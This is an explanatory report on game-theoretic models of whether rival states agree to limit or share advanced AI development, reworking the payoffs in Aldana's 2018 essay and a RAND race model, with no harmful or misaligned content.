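# Why states do or do not agree to limit or share AI development: the role of perceived benefits, harms, capabilities and the division of gains

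## The choice states face and the five games used to describe it

Advanced artificial intelligence could bring countries faster growth, better medicine and military strength. Here it means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all human cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly all of it. A system that its makers cannot control, or that helps people build new weapons, would also hurt countries that had no part in building it. Two rival states that expect both the gains and the danger can each press ahead alone, or they can agree to hold back or to share, and this report is about when they will agree.

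No higher authority can make states keep their agreements, a condition political scientists call anarchy. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) points out that states therefore cannot guarantee they will keep their promises in any treaty, and that the chance of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off. Yet governments often do agree to arms control and tariff truces. To explain why cooperation emerges in some cases and fails in others, Oye used elementary game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most formal work on AI agreements uses the same tools.

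### What an agreement could ask for

The most drastic agreement is a halt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence like the one that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for in October 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) even includes draft treaty language. Most such proposals treat the limits as temporary because a broad restriction also means forgoing the benefits of AI, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

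States could also slow down without stopping, or slow down first and stop later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a scheme in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Common safety rules, such as mandatory testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities, would be milder still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that such rules can work without any cap on how capable the systems become. Other agreements would have states share AI development or its benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, found plans to coordinate research, development and the distribution of benefits as well as safety. Sharing the benefits doesn't require joint development, since a state could receive some of the gains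 from a project in which it has no scientists.

Models usually reduce all of this to a choice between "cooperate" and "defect", but modelers define these words differently. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cooperating means developing AGI at a baseline pace, and defecting means going faster by taking resources away from risk mitigation. Neither option involves stopping development. In Roussel and colleagues' model, cooperating means pausing completely, while in Gan's it means pausing work on capabilities but continuing safety research. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the alternative to cooperation is sabotage.

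This matters because the value a state gets from cooperating depends on what "cooperate" means. A halt gives up the benefits of AI for as long as it lasts, so a government that badly wants growth may put little value on it. Safety rules require a smaller sacrifice. A treaty that shares results might be worth more to a weaker state than anything it could build alone, while joint development gives know-how to a rival that may later leave and keep it. So a diplomat can conclude very little about whether two states could sustain a ban from a proof that they can sustain a slower pace.

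### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibrium

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing to AGI, which they then argue against, as a table of this kind. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A payoff is a number that represents how much a state values an outcome, given its own beliefs.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
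| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to cooperate, A can get 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, so it defects. If A expects B to defect, A can get 0 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, so it still defects. Defecting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and also defects, so each state gets 2 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

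That bottom-right cell is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would then want to leave alone. The theory shows which outcomes would be stable, but not which of them people will reach.

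The four outcomes are abbreviated with a state's own choice first. CC is mutual cooperation and DD is mutual defection. DC means that the state defects while its rival cooperates, and CD means the reverse. In the table, each state ranks them DC > CC > DD > CD. When states choose only once and each knows what the other will do, only this order matters, so changing a payoff of 4 to 40 would make no difference. Oye notes that the size of the gaps between payoffs matters when the same states meet repeatedly, because a state then weighs a quick gain from cheating against the future cooperation it would lose.

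### The five games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 distinct games of this size in which both players face the same choices and payoffs and neither ranks any two outcomes equally. Five of them cover most of the argument about AI agreements.

The table above is a **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the order DC > CC > DD > CD. Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game in 1950. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, and the partner gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, in which both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

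*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how a nuclear arms race can produce the same order. In its example, building weapons costs 1. If one state builds them before its rival, it takes 2 from the rival, so the builder gains 1 overall and the rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, both stay at 0.

Trust cannot solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival will cooperate. The remedy is enforcement, a penalty large enough to make cheating the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish enforcement from verification, which lets a state check whether its rival is complying but does not by itself penalize cheating.

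In a **Stag Hunt** the order is CC > DC > DD > CD, so each player likes mutual cooperation best. The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places and none chases a passing rabbit. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* introduces the game with group work that fails unless everyone contributes. A student wants to work if she expects the others to, but would rather do something else if she doesn't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and neither choice is dominant. Players lack assurance that the others will cooperate, which is why people also call this an assurance game or trust dilemma. Good evidence of the other side's restraint can be enough to bring about cooperation, even without a penalty for defecting.

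In **Chicken**, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. Each driver most wants to hold course while the other swerves, and least wants a crash (DC > CC > CD > DD). Neither has a dominant strategy, and in each of the two equilibria exactly one driver swerves. Mutual swerving is unstable because a driver who knew the other was about to swerve would keep going. The urgent task is to avoid a crash, so the drivers need clear signals and some way of settling who yields. Oye argues that repeated play improves the prospects for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but that it may not help in Chicken, because a driver may refuse to swerve today in order to frighten the other into swerving tomorrow.

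**Deadlock** looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma to an outside observer, because defection is dominant for both states and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But in Deadlock both states prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation (DC > DD > CC > CD). Oye's example is a government that believes in economic self-sufficiency and prefers tariffs on both sides to free trade on both sides. One such government is enough to rule out a trade deal that benefits both. Inspectors and penalties do not solve the problem when a party does not want the agreement, and the only remedy is to change what the outcomes are worth to it.

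A risk of disaster can turn a Deadlock into a game in which both players would do better by cooperating. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop safely earn 1 point each per round, and two who both develop unsafely earn 2 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 2.4, while the safe one earns 0.6. Each round is therefore a Deadlock, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two consistently safe players expect 59 points each, while two consistently unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both would be better off if both were safe, although unsafe play still earns more in every round.

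The last game is **Harmony**, in which cooperating is each state's dominant strategy and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Several preference orders produce it. Oye's example is the committed free trader, who thinks open markets are good for his country even if every other country closes its own. His order is CC > CD > DC > DD. States in Harmony need no remedy because they would cooperate anyway, though they may still sign a treaty.

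Oye repeats advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who see conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and that those who see cooperation should suspect Harmony before crediting the parties with overcoming the temptation to defect. The advice is quite relevant to AI because a race between two powers could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Deadlock, or a Stag Hunt in which each expects the other to race. These games call for very different remedies, but the powers' conduct does not show which one they are in.

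### How one payoff changes the game

The five games differ only by small changes in payoffs. Bruns (2018) shows in *From Tragedy to Win-win* that swapping the rank of a few outcomes turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt and then into a game of fully aligned interests. The table below starts from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's initial payoffs and changes one payoff at a time, making the same change for both states.

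| Change | DC | CC | DD | CD | Game | A belief that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | |
| CC rises from 3 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Stag Hunt | A treaty would spread large gains safely |
| DC falls from 4 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Stag Hunt | Being first brings only a small lead |
| CC falls from 3 to 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Deadlock | A halt would forgo too much |
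| DD falls from 2 to −1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Chicken | A race by both is far deadlier than a race by one |
| CC is already 5, and DD falls from 2 to −1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | Harmony | Both the treaty gains and the danger of a two-sided race are large |

Any of these changes can happen just because a government revises its opinion of what AI will bring, without a new weapon or a new border. States have tried to change each other's opinions before. Oye recounts that in the SALT I arms talks, American negotiators set out to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

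Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing in this way. They lower DD from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, which leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma intact. They then lower DC from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest, and raise CC from 3 to 5 for what cooperation could achieve. The result is a Stag Hunt, but only because they still score a race by both sides (DD) at 1 and holding back alone (CD) at 0, even after their list of catastrophes. In a footnote they allow that human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. If a state accepted this and ranked DD below CD, their final table would be a Harmony game.

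A change in a state's beliefs seldom affects only one payoff, and the effect on the game depends on which payoffs change together. Abraham and colleagues assume that hasty development does the same harm whether one state accelerates or both do. A state whose rival is already racing therefore faces that harm whether or not it races too, so racing remains its best reply however severe the harm. Greater fear of accidents can turn their Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but it cannot change the game any further.

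A description of the danger also doesn't determine which game the players are in. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to match 1,612 entries in a catalog of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction between several parties, and it matched each of those to about three games on average. That average is generous because the researchers asked for inclusive matching, but it makes sense that a description of a risk fits several games until someone specifies how the players rank the outcomes.

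### Why two players

Nearly all of these models have two players, usually the United States and China, which held talks about AI in 2026. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world has many powers, but justify the simplification because the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are so concentrated. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) refers slightly more loosely to two major states or blocs. Oye and Gan agree that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, so assuming two players probably makes agreement look more likely than it is.

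The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer the pace of development, and their model leaves out companies' tactics. Oye acknowledged that the prisoners, hunters and drivers in such games have no factions or bureaucracies to stop them from carrying out their decisions. With this assumption, a modeler needs only one ranking of the four outcomes for each state and can ask what the state would have to believe to rank them that way. An essay written at Yale in 2018 used this approach when it first sorted AI coordination into games like these.

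## A 2018 theory that derives the game from what states believe

Ehrik Aldana wrote *A Theory of International AI Coordination* as a political science undergraduate at Yale. The Yale Review of International Studies published it in June 2018 in its issue for the Acheson Prize, which is for undergraduate essays. Aldana received an honorable mention, and the five finalists came from over 100 submissions, according to the Review's *Announcing the 2018 Acheson Prize Winners* (2018). The essay also won one of the $3,000 top prizes in *Solving the AI Race*, a contest run by the Prague AI company GoodAI, although the judges thought none of the 59 entries was a complete solution.

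Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a table of payoffs and adjust the numbers by argument. Aldana calculates the payoffs themselves from each government's beliefs about how likely AI is to turn out well or badly and how much that would matter. This makes the theory easy to check. Three of the four published examples are correct apart from some misprints, but the fourth is a different game from the one Aldana says it is. The error arises because the payoffs leave out what a state would lose by holding back while its rival raced ahead.

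### What goes into the payoffs

Aldana imagines two states deciding whether to keep to an agreement that sets, monitors and enforces safety standards. The states may also develop AI together under the agreement. Each state estimates how likely the joint effort, its own program and its rival's program are to produce beneficial AI, and how likely each is to produce harmful AI. It also estimates the value it would gain from beneficial AI (b), the damage it would suffer from harmful AI (h), and its share of the joint benefits (d). The theory does not include a share for harm because Aldana assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both states equally.

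Aldana's notation has a separate symbol for each state's belief about each program. Shorter letters will do here:

- P and Q are the chances that the agreement produces beneficial AI and harmful AI.
- p and q are the same chances for the state's own program.
- r is the chance that the rival's program produces harmful AI.

All of these are one state's beliefs, so the two states can disagree about every number. The payoffs to a state are then:

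| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate (CC) | P·b·d − Q·h |
| It defects alone (DC) | P·b·d − Q·h + p·b − q·h |
| It cooperates alone (CD) | P·b·d − Q·h − r·h |
| Both defect (DD) | p·b − q·h − r·h |

If both states cooperate, each gets its share of what the agreement is likely to achieve, minus the harm the agreement might do. A state that defects alone cheats in secret, keeping its share of the agreement and adding the benefits and risks of its own program. The other state still gets its share but also faces the danger from the cheat's program. If both defect, there is no agreement, and each state gets only the benefits of its own program while facing the risks of both programs.

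Aldana adds the condition that harmful AI should be most likely when both states defect and least likely when both cooperate. This condition comes from an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competitors skimp on safety to win.

### Reducing the payoffs to three numbers

The simplification that follows is not in the essay, though it uses only Aldana's formulas. The same groups of terms keep turning up together, so three numbers can replace them:

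- y = P·b·d − Q·h, the net value of the agreement to a state
- x = p·b − q·h, the net value of its own program
- z = r·h, the harm it expects from its rival's program

Mutual cooperation now gives y. Defecting alone gives y + x, cooperating alone gives y − z, and mutual defection gives x − z.

If a state expects its rival to cooperate, it gets y by cooperating and y + x by defecting, so it defects if x is positive. If it expects its rival to defect, it gets y − z by cooperating and x − z by defecting, so it defects if x is greater than y.

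| | x is above y | x is below y |
|---|---|---|
| **x is positive** | Prisoner's Dilemma if y exceeds x − z, otherwise Deadlock | Chicken |
| **x is negative** | Stag Hunt, if z is large enough | Harmony |

The harm a state expects from its rival, z, appears in neither comparison. The state suffers that harm whether or not it races too, so fear of the rival's accidents never changes its own best choice in this model. But z does affect which game the two states are in. If z is large, both would prefer mutual cooperation to a race and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, while if z is small, neither wants an agreement and the game is Deadlock.

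Chicken arises when a state's own program is worth something but the agreement is worth more. The state would like to have both, but if its rival has already defected, it would rather stay in the agreement than leave. This preference makes sense only because, in the formulas, the agreement still produces its full value y with one member missing.

The Stag Hunt corner is stranger because it requires y < x < 0. (For the full Stag Hunt order, z must also be larger than the loss the state expects from the agreement.) Each state must therefore expect its own program to do more harm than good, and the agreement to be even worse. It's hard to see why a government would sign that agreement, because if joint development is likely to do net harm, the obvious alternative is to build nothing.

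### Recalculating the examples

In the essay's Deadlock example, both states value beneficial AI at 13 and put the cost of harmful AI at 7. Each thinks that either national program has a 70 percent chance of going well and a 30 percent chance of going badly. They think the agreement would be only slightly safer, at 75 and 25 percent, and each expects half of the joint benefits. This gives:

- y = 0.75 × 13 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 7 = 3.125
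- x = 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 7 = 7
- z = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1

Since x is positive and above y, defecting is dominant. Mutual defection gives 7 − 2.1 = 4.9 and mutual cooperation gives only 3.125, so the game is Deadlock. The agreement halves the prize and raises safety by five percentage points, which neither state considers worthwhile.

The same steps give the other rows below. The last two rows come from the essay's Stag Hunt example, in which the two states hold different beliefs.

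| Published as | b | h | y | x | z | CC | DC | CD | DD | Recalculated game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 13 | 7 | 3.125 | 7 | 2.1 | 3.125 | 10.125 | 1.025 | 4.9 | Deadlock |
| Chicken | 10 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −0.9 | −4 | Chicken |
| Stag Hunt, state A | 7 | 17 | 0.19 | −5 | 5.1 | 0.19 | −4.81 | −4.91 | −10.1 | Harmony |
| Stag Hunt, state B | 7 | 17 | 2.71 | −0.2 | 10.2 | 2.71 | 2.51 | −7.49 | −10.4 | Harmony |

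**Chicken.** In this example, each national program is equally likely to produce beneficial or harmful AI, while the agreement has a 90 percent chance of going well. A state's own program is therefore barely worth having (0.5). The payoffs are in the right order for Chicken, but Aldana draws two conclusions from the game that are hard to defend. One is that a rational state should expect to cooperate. However, one side defects in each of the two equilibria already described, and the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* adds a third, in which both states choose at random and may both defect. In Aldana's example, each state defects in this third equilibrium with probability x/y, or about 14 percent, so both defect about 2 percent of the time.

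Aldana also expects Chicken to be rare in AI, because it describes a single moment, such as when two states have each built a superintelligence but not yet released it. But the formulas don't include time. They produce Chicken whenever a state expects to gain from going alone but to gain more from the agreement, which doesn't seem an unusual belief for a government.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, state A's payoffs are 3.2 for mutual cooperation, 7.6 for defecting alone, 1.2 for cooperating alone and 2.4 for mutual defection. These fit the formulas with y = 3.2, x = 4.4 and z = 2. State B's corresponding payoffs are 3.2, 9, 0.8 and 2.6, which cannot all be right. The first three imply x = 5.8 and z = 2.4, so mutual defection should be worth 3.4 to B. If the 2.6 is the misprint, B prefers mutual defection to the agreement, which is a Deadlock ranking. If the misprint is the 9 or the 0.8,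 B is still in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a less serious error, the Deadlock table lists B's payoff from mutual cooperation as 1.25, when B has the same beliefs as A and should also get 3.125.

**Stag Hunt.** All eight published payoffs in this example fit the formulas, so its problem is not a misprint. Both states value AI at 7 and fear a loss of 17. A thinks its own program is equally likely to go well or badly, and both believe the agreement has a 90 percent chance of success. B would get 70 percent of the benefits and A 30 percent.

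In a Stag Hunt, a state that expects its rival to defect should want to defect too. But if B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −7.49 by cooperating and −10.4 by defecting. Each state is better off cooperating whatever the other does, so this is Harmony. (Oye reserves that word for states that would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, and A misses that standard by a tenth of a point. It makes no difference to the choice, because neither state can ever gain by defecting.)

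The mistake may have gone unnoticed because the essay describes the Stag Hunt incorrectly. Aldana gives the right preference order, CC > DC > DD > CD, but then writes that cooperating is each state's dominant strategy. Cooperating isn't dominant in that order, because a state does better by defecting if the other defects. Both Aldana's description and the example fit Harmony instead.

### The missing loss from holding back alone

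Aldana's payoffs can't produce a sensible Stag Hunt because a state loses nothing by being the only one to abstain. If its rival defects, the abstainer faces a greater risk of accident, but it would also face that risk if it raced. The payoffs don't include any wars, markets or influence it could lose to a rival with advanced AI. Aldana lists a state's estimate of how likely its rival is to build *beneficial* AI among the variables, but the formulas never use it. So a state's payoffs are the same whether its rival is certain to succeed or certain to get nothing.

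This is odd because Aldana argues elsewhere in the essay that the first mover's advantage will be decisive, since AI may improve too quickly for others to catch up. If so, the state left behind should have a very bad payoff.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the potential loss from being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. A starving hunter, he pointed out, will probably chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he can't survive a mistake. Jervis found the same fear of exploitation in a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would have spent money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain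 would be much worse off, so the memorandum favored building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. Aldana includes mutual restraint but leaves out the loss from one-sided restraint that the British planners counted.

Subtracting a further loss, L, from the payoff for cooperating alone fixes this. That payoff becomes y − z − L, and the other three stay the same. A state that expects its rival to cooperate still defects only if x is positive. But a state that expects its rival to defect now compares x − z with y − z − L, so it defects if x + L is greater than y.

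In the essay's Stag Hunt example, this happens for A when L is above 0.19 + 5 = 5.19, and for B when L is above 2.71 + 0.2 = 2.91. With L at 6, for instance, A's payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.19 | −10.91 |
| **A defects** | −4.81 | −10.1 |

Once L is above about 5.2, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the example is a true Stag Hunt and a race that neither state wants can sustain itself. If L is the same for both states and lies between 2.91 and 5.19, B would defect if it expected A to, but A still has no reason to defect. B can work that out, so mutual cooperation remains the only equilibrium.

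A loss of 5.2 is about three-quarters of the value these states put on beneficial AI. The unused belief, each state's estimate of its rival's chance of success, gives another way to judge the size of that loss. A thinks B's program has a 70 percent chance of success, so if A suffers the loss only when B succeeds, the loss must be more than about 7.4. B gives A's program a 40 percent chance, which puts B's figure at about 7.3. Both are slightly above 7, the value each state puts on beneficial AI. So the example becomes a Stag Hunt if each state would dislike the other succeeding alone slightly more than it would value its own success. Many governments probably do feel that way about their main rival, and this winner's advantage is central to later models.

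Adding L can only make agreement harder. It turns Harmony into a Stag Hunt and can turn Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in Aldana's Chicken example once L is above 3.1. The original formulas therefore make cooperation look easier than it would be for any state that fears falling behind.

Officials can disagree sharply about how large this loss is. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". If the opponents were right, the United States could wait to see what the Soviets did. More generally, Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to defect merely because its rival might.

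### What the formulas assume about the agreement

Two more of Aldana's assumptions affect the results, and a third belongs to the condition about safety that the examples don't fully apply.

The first assumption, that a cheat keeps its share of the agreement's benefits, makes sense as long as the cheating stays secret. If the other state discovers it and cuts the cheat off, the cheat has only its own program but still faces the danger from the joint one. In the Chicken example, the payoff for defecting alone then falls from 4.1 to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, below the 3.6 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating becomes the dominant strategy, and the game becomes Harmony. In the Deadlock example, the same penalty cuts the payoff from 10.125 to 5.25, which is still more than the 3.125 from cooperating. Exclusion therefore deters states that value the agreement highly but has little effect on those that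 never thought it was worth much.

Aldana also assumes that the agreement produces AI. A complete halt would produce no joint benefits and, at least in principle, no joint accidents, so y would be zero. The two comparisons then become the same, and a state defects whenever its own program has a positive value. That rules out Chicken, and without L it rules out the Stag Hunt too. Two states that expect AI to do them more good than harm would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma if z is larger than x and in Deadlock if z is smaller. Aldana's Chicken example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when a halt replaces the joint project. Similar states could therefore need much stronger enforcement for a ban than for shared development, even with the same beliefs about AI.

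Aldana writes that racing makes harmful AI more likely, but in the examples each national program is as dangerous when both states race as when only one does. The total danger is greater only because there are two programs. If competition also made both states careless, a modest increase in each program's chance of harm, with an equal fall in its chance of success, would change the result of the Deadlock example. Once the chance of harm rises from 30 percent to about 37 percent, mutual defection becomes worse than mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above about 44 percent, mutual defection is worse even than cooperating alone, and the game is Chicken.

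### Aldana's advice to governments

The policy advice draws on *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985), which examines three ways to slow an arms race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly by tying one's own effort to the rival's, and negotiating formally. Aldana takes from it the view that trying all three at once would be a mistake and may be impossible, so a government should find out which game it is in before choosing one.

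For a Prisoner's Dilemma, Aldana recommends putting resources into ensuring that states comply, which is the right remedy for that game. Aldana also suggests that a state could send a signal by restraining itself, perhaps with a domestic ban on AI weapons, and so reduce what its rival thinks it would gain from developing AI. The formulas give this idea little support. If A's restraint makes its program less dangerous, B expects less harm from A, but that harm doesn't affect B's best choice. Reducing it could even weaken B's interest in an agreement. In the essay's Prisoner's Dilemma example, a state in A's position would prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation if z fell from 2 to below 1.2. Restraint would have to reduce b, the value the rival places on AI, which would be hard for a signal to do. Oye adds a more practical worry: when a state limits what it could gain by exploiting others,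 it often makes itself easier to exploit.

For a Stag Hunt, the advice is to negotiate and persuade the rival of one's peaceful intentions before the opportunity passes. For example, a leader could publicly and dramatically acknowledge the danger and offer to talk. This advice suits a true Stag Hunt, but it would be unnecessary in the essay's own example because both states would cooperate anyway.

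Aldana's last proposal is to change the game by convincing the public or the elite that AI could be catastrophic. How well this works depends on how much safer the agreement is than a national program. In the Chicken example it is much safer, and h only has to rise from 9 to just above 10 before each state's own program loses its value and the game becomes Harmony. In the Deadlock example, h must rise from 7 to above 12 just to reach a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting remains dominant until h is above 30. Well before that, at 19.5, the states would expect the agreement itself to do more harm than good. A campaign that frightens a government without convincing it that cooperation is safer may therefore achieve little.

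The gap in the payoffs also makes it easy to overlook a useful policy, which is to reduce the loss from holding back alone. Jervis's example is a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He thought the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush to leave before the others. Similarly, a state could risk holding back under an AI agreement if it knew it could catch up or would receive some of the results.

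Aldana acknowledges that the theory has only two players, though a third state could join the race and complicate any deal. It also leaves out repeated play, imperfect information, economic policy, ideology and political institutions. The inputs are very hard to measure, and Aldana doubts that even a government could put numbers on how capable it is or how much it stands to gain or lose, but thinks rough forecasts are still worth making. The simplified version needs less precision, because an analyst can identify a state's best choices without measuring b and h. The analyst only has to ask whether the state would want its own program if its rival held back, and whether it would hold back even if its rival did not.

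## What being first is thought to be worth

Governments can expect AI to make them rich and still have no reason to hurry. If the country that comes second gets nearly the same medicines, growth and weapons as the first, it loses little by waiting. Countries have reason to race only if coming first brings more than coming second, a difference called the winner's advantage. Aldana's formulas leave it out, but the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues treats it as central.

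### A payoff for first place and a payoff for second

In the RAND model, it is certain that one of two countries will develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff A, and the other gets B, which is what it can gain by adopting AGI once its rival has built it. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to the baseline pace (cooperate) or accelerate (defect).

If both states choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state is still first with probability x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c when AGI arrives, from an accident, misuse or a conflict between great powers. The table gives the payoffs in general form and for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, with a small and a large c.

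| Outcome | Payoff to a state | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (CC) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It defects alone (DC) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It cooperates alone (CD) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both defect (DD) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

Suppose a state expects its rival to be cautious. By accelerating, it raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The state accelerates if

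(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If a state expects its rival to accelerate, it always accelerates too, because it faces c either way and accelerating raises its chance of winning from x to 0.5, the same gain as when its rival holds back. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, and a Stag Hunt when it is smaller. In the example, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is 1 and a Stag Hunt when c is 3.

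This condition does not depend on the total benefit of AI. Adding 100 to both A and B raises every payoff by 100 but leaves the dividing line at 1.6. Raising only B, from 2 to 9, makes AI more valuable overall but lowers the line to 0.2, so almost any fear of accidents is enough to end the Prisoner's Dilemma. Abraham and colleagues take A and B to be positive, but the algebra also works for negative values. With A at −2 and B at −10, the line is still 1.6, and two states would race to build something that both would prefer not to exist. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that, above a certain market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

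The total drops out of the condition because AGI arrives whatever the two states choose. It would matter again if development were halted, so a government can't use this condition to judge a ban. Roussel and colleagues model a ban and include the winner's advantage as one variable among several.

Whether the game is a Stag Hunt also depends on how the shared cost compares with the expected gain from accelerating, not with the full advantage of being first. In the example, being first is worth 8 more than being second, but accelerating raises a state's chance of being first by only 20 percentage points, so it is worth a fifth of that advantage, or 1.6. The shared cost of 3 is higher than this, so the game is already a Stag Hunt. Abraham and colleagues summarize their result as a contest between the benefits of being first and the risks of haste, which makes cooperation sound harder than it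 is in their formula. How much harder depends on x. If speed nearly settles the race (x = 0.05), the threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.6, and if speed hardly matters (x = 0.45), it falls to 0.4. They mention one reason why speed might matter less than governments think: a hasty program could have small accidents that turn the public against it and stall it.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

Governments can change their pace of AI development over time. In game theory, players can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, each cheats in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Abraham and colleagues think neither case fits AGI, because AGI arrives only once and the game then ends.

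In their repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. A round without it still pays something, because AI that falls short of AGI is useful too. In the simplest case each state picks a pace and sticks to it. Its expected total is then the one-shot payoff plus p/(1 − p) times the interim return, where p/(1 − p) is the number of rounds it can expect to wait. If C is the interim return when both are cautious and F is the return to a state that accelerates alone, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

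((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

If A, B and x stay as before and c is 1, the one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this example, each state earns an interim return of 1 in every round in which both are cautious and 0.8 in any other round, perhaps because rushed products fail more often. These returns are illustrative and don't come from RAND.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Both stay cautious | State accelerates, rival never reacts | State accelerates, rival follows from the next round |
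|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 75% | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

At a 10 percent chance per round, the states can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. Accelerating loses 0.2 in each round, or 1.8 in all, for a gain of 0.6 when AGI comes. At 50 percent, they can expect only one such round, so the loss is 0.2 and accelerating is the better choice. Accelerating becomes better than restraint once the states think the chance of arrival is above 25 percent per round, even if their views of AGI's value and danger have not changed.

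Abraham and colleagues list distant AGI among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but whether it does depends on the model's other values. Suppose c is 3 and a state that accelerates alone earns 1.2 per round instead of 0.8. The interim profit then tempts states to accelerate, while the risk of an accident deters them. They race for the profit while AGI is far off, but restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of its arrival passes 12.5 percent. So if governments came to fear an accident more than they valued being first, they could become more willing to cooperate as AGI approached.

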